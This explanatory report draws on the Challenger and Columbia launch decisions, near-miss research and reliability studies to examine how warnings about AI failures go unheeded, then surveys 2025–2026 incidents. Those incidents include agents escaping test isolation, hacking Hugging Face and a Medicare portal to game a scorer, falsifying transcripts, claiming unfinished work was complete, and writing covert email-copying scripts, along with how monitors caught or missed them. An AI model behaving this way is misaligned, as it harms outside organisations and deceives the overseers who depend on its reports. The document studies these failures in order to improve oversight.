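On the evening of 27 January, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers told NASA that it should not launch if the rings were colder than 12°C (53°F), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Cold rubber springs back slowly, and in flight the ring had to seal in well under a second. In one laboratory test at 24°C, a ring lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds. At 10°C, it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

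Marshall's managers had reasons to doubt the recommendation. Soot had also passed the rings on a flight at 24°C, and rings had sealed in two tests at −1°C, though not in a real joint. NASA had no minimum temperature for the joint, so Thiokol was in effect proposing a new rule on the eve of a launch. Boisjoly couldn't quantify the danger when asked. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the company's advice.

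Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took about half an hour. Two engineers kept arguing against the launch, and by Boisjoly's account no engineer argued for it. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend the launch. Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but that evening it was trying, without success, to prove that the boosters would fail.

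Marshall's managers did not pass on the engineers' objections to the officials who made the final decision. The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

The flight records contained better evidence than anyone presented that night. The managers compared the temperatures of only the flights that had damage, which ranged from 12°C to 24°C with no clear pattern. They should also have included the flights without damage. All four flights at 17°C or below had damage in the joints between segments, compared with three of the 20 flights at 19°C or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300.

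### How damage became normal

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette, because each safe flight made people more willing to take the same risk again. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her conclusion that nobody was gambling, because engineering analysis and safe flights had convinced people at NASA that the risk was acceptable. In this process, which she called the normalization of deviance, people repeatedly depart from a design or safety standard until the departures seem ordinary to them, even though outsiders are shocked.

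Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how the warnings looked at the time. A flight with little or no booster damage often followed one with damage, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Some of the worst damage occurred in such unusual conditions that they didn't expect it again. When damage became frequent, they took its regularity as a sign that the boosters were behaving as predicted. Senior officials depended on the project's own engineers for information, so each layer of review mostly confirmed the judgement of the layer below.

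Vaughan also notes that NASA did stop flights to repair faults it considered a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct. That supports the hope that people act on the most obvious dangers. The O-rings were a harder case because everyone involved could see the damage but disagreed about what it meant.

In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and investigators found that NASA's managers had grown used to it, much as they had grown used to O-ring damage. The investigators also criticised decisions made during the flight, citing missed opportunities and "blocked or ineffective communications channels", as quoted by Spaceflight Now. Engineers had wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers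 did not obtain them.

NASA officials rejected the comparison with Challenger, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster*. They pointed out that since 1986 even junior employees had been able to raise concerns that could halt a launch. Vaughan agrees that many of the reforms were real. But the new safety office never got the independent authority the Challenger commission had asked for, and the local safety offices were still funded by the programmes they oversaw.

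### Experiments on near misses

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested whether people learn from disasters they avoid by luck. In one experiment, participants judged a manager who had skipped a design review to launch an unmanned spacecraft on time. In one version, the mission went well. In a second, a design flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right place. In a third, the same flaw destroyed the spacecraft. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free mission, and much lower after the loss, although he had made the same decisions each time.

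In another experiment, participants controlled a rover on Mars and had to decide whether to drive through a likely sandstorm. All knew that a severe storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Half also learned that the rover had driven through earlier storms unharmed. Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen later reported in *Harvard Business Review* that about 75% of this group drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

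Both groups put the chance of failure at 40%. Earlier escapes can be good evidence that a risk is smaller than people thought, but the participants who knew about them had instead become more comfortable with the same risk. Nobody could die in this experiment, and participants might have been more careful with a real spacecraft.

How people interpret a near miss also affects how they respond to later risks. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) studied this using situations such as a hurricane and an oil rig threatened by a storm. People took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

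### Signs that look clear only afterwards

Before the Challenger disaster, managers had to choose among many warnings without knowing which of them mattered. The shuttle had hundreds of parts that could have destroyed it, engineers worried about many of them, and managers could not ground the shuttle for every warning. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the commission's verdict as a failure to prevent "a predictable accident", but anyone who tells the story now knows which part failed. If another part had failed, investigators would have found the memos about that part and asked why nobody had acted on them.

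In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people judge an outcome more likely once they are told it happened. His participants read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Those who weren't told the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, compared with 57% among those told that the British had won. Being told that the Gurkhas had won raised the average estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21% to 38%. The ending participants read also affected which facts in the passage they considered important. In a further experiment, people tried to answer as if they didn't know the ending, but it still influenced them.

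Even someone free of this bias would have to allow for false alarms. Suppose 1 launch in 1,000 is doomed, and an alarm goes off before 90% of doomed launches and 5% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 launches, the alarm goes off before 90 of the 100 doomed ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or about 1.8%, precede a doomed launch. When a manager ignores an alarm, the launch will nearly always succeed, which gives the manager one more reason to ignore the next alarm.

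A manager who hears a single alarm can therefore be excused for not concluding that the launch is doomed, and an alarm before a disaster doesn't prove that anyone was negligent. But doing nothing is still inexcusable, because the alarm has raised the risk from 0.1% to 1.8%. If a delay would let engineers find and fix the fault, delaying after every alarm is worthwhile as long as losing a shuttle costs more than about 57 times as much as a delay. A cheaper response is to test again. If a second, independent test is equally accurate and also gives an alarm, the chance that the launch is doomed rises to about 24%, and a third such alarm raises it to about 85%.

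What people conclude from a warning also depends on how dangerous they already think a launch is. Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. Given the same warning, the two groups would reach very different conclusions.

| Believed risk per launch | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
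| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% |

Someone who believed the lowest figure would have good reason to dismiss almost any warning. But 24 safe flights could not justify that belief. Even if 1 launch in 25 failed on average, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be 38%. In *Lost in Space*, Pielke (2024) says that simple probability and the shuttle's flight history made him nearly certain that NASA would lose another shuttle after Challenger.

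Hindsight therefore explains only part of what looks wrong about the launch. Before the accident, Boisjoly had written his memo and the engineers had advised against flying, naming the right part and the right reason. Managers could have waited for a warmer day without first settling who was right. The hindsight objection applies more strongly to the temperature comparison, since people who know that cold caused the disaster will look for a pattern in the temperatures. But that evening's discussion was about the cold, and the managers already had the records.

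### When the people who see the danger do not decide

Thiokol's engineers thought it was too dangerous to launch the space shuttle Challenger, but the NASA officials who gave final approval never heard their objection. Similarly, an entomologist at a ministry could spot an error in an AI's pest-control plan, and the minister could still approve the plan because nobody passed the objection on.

Suppose somebody competent notices 90% of the disastrous flaws in an AI system's work. Half the time, that person convinces a manager, and half of those managers get the decision changed. Only 22.5% of the flaws are stopped before they do harm. Making every flaw obvious to the first person would raise this to 25%. Increasing the chances of convincing a manager and of changing the decision from 50% to 75% each would instead raise it to about 51%. An organisation like this would gain much more from handling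 objections better than from making errors easier to see.

A more reliable AI system could make people quicker to dismiss warnings. As disastrous outputs become rarer, a larger share of the alarms about them will be false, even if the alarm works as well as before. Near misses could have a similar effect if developers often see a system exceed its permissions without doing harm.

The shuttle disasters show that a flaw can cause a disaster even when specialists recognise it in time. Like other case histories, they can't show how often people ignore obvious dangers.

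### Organisations that respond to weak signals

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley began studying organisations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations. Staff in such organisations report small failures and treat them as signs of larger ones. They distrust simple explanations, and in an emergency they let the person who knows most about the problem decide, regardless of rank. On an American aircraft carrier, even a junior sailor can stop a landing if something looks wrong on the deck.

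Practices like these might have helped at Thiokol, where the people who knew most about the joint had no say in the final decision, but the evidence that they work is fairly weak. Researchers chose these organisations for their good safety records, so they couldn't tell whether others with the same practices had more accidents. Aircraft carriers also have large crews and land planes thousands of times a year, which gives them far more experience to learn from than NASA had after 24 flights. Space Insider's *Navigating Organizational Pressures Could Reduce Future Spaceflight Accidents, Study Suggests* describes a proposal that NASA adopt such practices, not a test of whether they would work.

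The evidence about what makes people report problems is somewhat better. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes a study by Madsen and colleagues of two decades of unmanned NASA flights. NASA was more likely to recognise and report near misses when its leaders emphasised safety over other goals. Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson found in the 1990s that better-led nursing teams recorded more medication errors, apparently because nurses were more willing to admit them. A rise in reported failures may therefore be a good sign, and an organisation with very few reports may be hiding its problems.

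Reporting a problem is not enough by itself, since engineers had documented the O-ring damage in detail before Challenger was lost. Setting rules in advance for when work must stop could help, because people write them before they are under pressure to continue. NASA had such a rule, a launch constraint imposed in July 1985, but the manager who imposed it could also waive it, and he did so for six flights in a row. Requiring somebody outside the project to approve each waiver would have made waivers harder to get, but it would also have caused more delays for false alarms.

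## What AI failures looked like in 2025 and 2026

AI developers have already had to decide, as NASA's managers did, whether a warning was serious enough to stop work. The most relevant failures from 2025 and 2026 are of two kinds: AI agents did things nobody had authorised, such as breaking into another organisation's computers, or they handed over work that looked finished but wasn't.

### The attack on Hugging Face

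In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators, from METR (which tests AI systems) and Redwood Research, concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

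Nobody needed special insight to see that this was wrong. Some agents noted in their own reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the staff on call traced it to agents using the board but decided the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Security staff closed the flaws they found, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

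The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed within days, largely with the help of its own AI tools, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the attack public on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack only on 20 July, after a separate alarm about its internal systems, and said so publicly a day later.

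The decision to let the test continue on 27 June probably seemed more reasonable that day than it does in hindsight, because OpenAI was testing whether the agents could break into software and staff had reason to expect suspicious activity. Poor communication also played a part. The leaders who handled the July crash did not know what the message board meant, although others at the company had seen it weeks before. OpenAI's account gives less support to the idea that rule-breaking had come to seem normal, as O-ring damage did at NASA, although the staff on call knew about the board and still let the agents continue.

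### How long the acts stayed hidden

| What happened | When | When the developer knew | Who noticed first | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face | 16 July, and by OpenAI on 21 July |
| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | OpenAI | 23 September |
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | From April | By 30 July | | 30 July |
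| OpenAI agents left each other messages on a German wiki | By June | Unclear | The wiki's moderators | September |

In a breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got past restrictions on a statistics portal and retrieved files that were not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI found the breach during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address where the public can report security problems. Staff read the email the next day, confirmed the flaw four days later and rated the incident low-impact. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

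The breach therefore became public after 97 days. OpenAI took up to 55 days to find it and at least another 29 to report it, and the government took 13 to announce it. Some of the delay was deliberate, since OpenAI publishes incidents affecting other organisations more slowly for security reasons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The 55 days better reflect how hard the breach was to notice, though OpenAI found it then only because it went back to look. The Australian government's own systems never detected it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

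The agents on the German wiki made little effort to hide at first. About half of their accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, according to outside researchers whose investigation was described by Fortune (2026). When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup page. The activity later stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had discovered the activity and shut the agents down, but the public learned of it only from the researchers' report.

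Anthropic's breaches happened during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reports.

More cases came to light in the autumn. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that they involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

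### Obvious acts that nobody was watching

Almost all of these acts would have been obvious to anyone who read the records, but they continued because nobody did. The tests that led to the Hugging Face attack involved tens of thousands of agents. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of their analysis to AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable.

An automatic monitor might have been enough. OpenAI's products use a system that reviews agents' actions. After the attack, OpenAI ran this system on some of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged many dangerous actions. OpenAI also reports that its models can be over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them when they run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Both results come from OpenAI's own checks, made when it already knew what to look for. They suggest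 that customers were safer than the incident implies. But developers usually run their newest models internally first, and in this case OpenAI did so with fewer safeguards.

Monitors also depend on honest records. Wijk and colleagues evaluated agents' transcripts and found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them. The agents made these small falsifications in the belief that the scorer would read the transcripts, which an overseer would also have read.

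The two best-documented cases offer some hope that worse failures are easier to see. The agents did far more damage at Hugging Face than at the Medicare portal, and Hugging Face noticed within days while the Australian government noticed nothing. A large attack leaves more traces than a single agent reading a few files. But Hugging Face is a technology company with its own AI tools for detecting intruders, so the difference in detection may be due to who was attacked. And if OpenAI's "critical" rating measures harm, the two critical incidents that stayed hidden for months are evidence that worse failures aren't easier to see.

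### Work that looked finished

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote in April 2026, describes the other kind of failure. Greenblatt had been giving long, difficult projects to two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. They often stopped before finishing and reported success, with long lists of what they had done and little mention of what was missing.

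In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reorganise a program so that he could interrupt it while it ran. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests all passed, because they were still testing the old code. He noticed only when he tried a few things himself and they didn't work. Another time, a model ran a script to set up new computers, saw it fail and reported that the job was done. He found out when he started to use the machines.

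These faults were hard to see in the models' reports but easy to find by using the work. The models also usually admitted them when Greenblatt asked. Often he only had to ask, "Did you complete the full instructions?" Unlike the security prompts in the code-review experiments, this question doesn't require the person asking to know what kind of fault to expect, but it works only while the system answers honestly. Greenblatt suspected that training had rewarded the models for appearing to succeed, and he did not think they were deliberately sabotaging his projects.

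Other AI systems were easier to fool than he was. When he had them review the work, the models' write-ups sometimes convinced them that a failed project had succeeded, occasionally even after he had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Projects that involved cheating tended to achieve less but look better, so the reviewers' scores were a poor guide to progress. AI critics have a much better record on published proofs, perhaps because the people who wrote those proofs had not learned to impress an AI reader.

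Greenblatt's evidence comes from one researcher's experience with unusually demanding projects, and he expects these problems to be much rarer in ordinary programming. He also says it is often hard to tell misbehaviour from lack of ability.

OpenAI found a related case while investigating its own training. It had told an agent to recreate a piece of software, but the agent broke into the system that held the original, handed in a copy and received a high reward. The copy would have looked like excellent work to anyone who judged only the result. OpenAI also found that agents probed forbidden parts of their surroundings more often as this training run went on, and that the training had rewarded some of this behaviour. This is direct evidence that a checker that sees only the output can teach a system to cheat in ways the output doesn't show, which is part of the selection argument.

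### Cheating on impossible tasks

Developers measure dishonesty partly by giving models impossible tasks, where any claim of success must be false. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reported results on impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task 29% of the time. Greenblatt gives about 20% for Claude Mythos Preview, even with clear instructions not to cheat. The three figures come from different conditions, so they can't be used to rank the models.

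This matters more to users who often set tasks that the system can't do. Suppose the system completes every possible task and falsely claims success on 29% of the impossible ones. If 1 task in 20 is impossible, only about 1.5% of its claims of success are false. If half are impossible, the share rises to about 22%. People who give AI systems the hardest work would therefore see the highest share of false claims, and they may be the least able to recognise them.

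Impossible tasks contributed to the unauthorised acts too. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI reports that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Letting a system give up without penalty might reduce both kinds of failure, although a developer can't always tell in advance which tasks are impossible.

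### Failures that people caught

Many AI failures are still easy to catch, as Bowkis and colleagues concede. Cai reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents running on models from OpenAI and Anthropic created fake online identities and took unauthorised actions against real people. The Institute caught the agents and disclosed what they had done. In one case, the maintainer of an open-source project had rejected an agent's malicious code.

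A similar case followed in October, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account of reporting by the technology site BleepingComputer. The research company Trajectory Labs told about 40 agents to obtain the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist, and never to give up. The agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath. Epoch AI noticed, set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff, and received 487 messages in three hours. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

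In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

Tests are good at finding frequent failures. If a model exceeds its permissions in 2% of tasks, it should do so about ten times in 500 tests. But if it does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, there is only a 0.5% chance of seeing it in 500 tests. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that developers can recognise a frequent fault and act on it, even when doing so hurts them considerably, but we can't infer much from it about whether they would recognise a single bad plan.

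Detection may also be improving. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI disclosed this within weeks, much sooner than it had disclosed the Medicare breach, though no other organisation was involved this time.

### What the record leaves out

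Manifold Security has listed 59 public cases from July 2025 to September 2026 in which AI agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. The company sells protection against such incidents. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and only 12% gave the exact model and version.

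The 70-day figure probably understates how long such acts stay hidden, because the list can't include acts that haven't been discovered. Suppose 100 incidents all happened six months ago, and each one still hidden has a 10% chance of coming to light each month. By now, about 47 would be known, and half of those would have come to light within about three months. But it would take about seven months for half of all 100 to come to light.

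The record also depends on which developers looked for failures. OpenAI has more recorded incidents partly because it searched billions of old runs, and a developer that never searched would appear to have a cleaner history. Like the case histories of failed bridges and medicines, the record leaves out most failures that people stopped early, so it can't show what share of failures people catch.

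Small harms in everyday use are especially likely to be missing. In August 2026, the Australian government's cybersecurity agency (ASD, 2026) described an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The assistant's owner got what they had asked for, and the other customer might have assumed the class was full.

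Faulty work is even harder to count, because bad advice doesn't leave the kind of computer traces that usually let investigators discover a break-in months later. When a project fails because of bad advice, the people involved may blame bad luck or their own mistakes. Public lists of AI incidents therefore consist mostly of acts that sound outrageous when described, and include very few plausible plans that turned out to be wrong.
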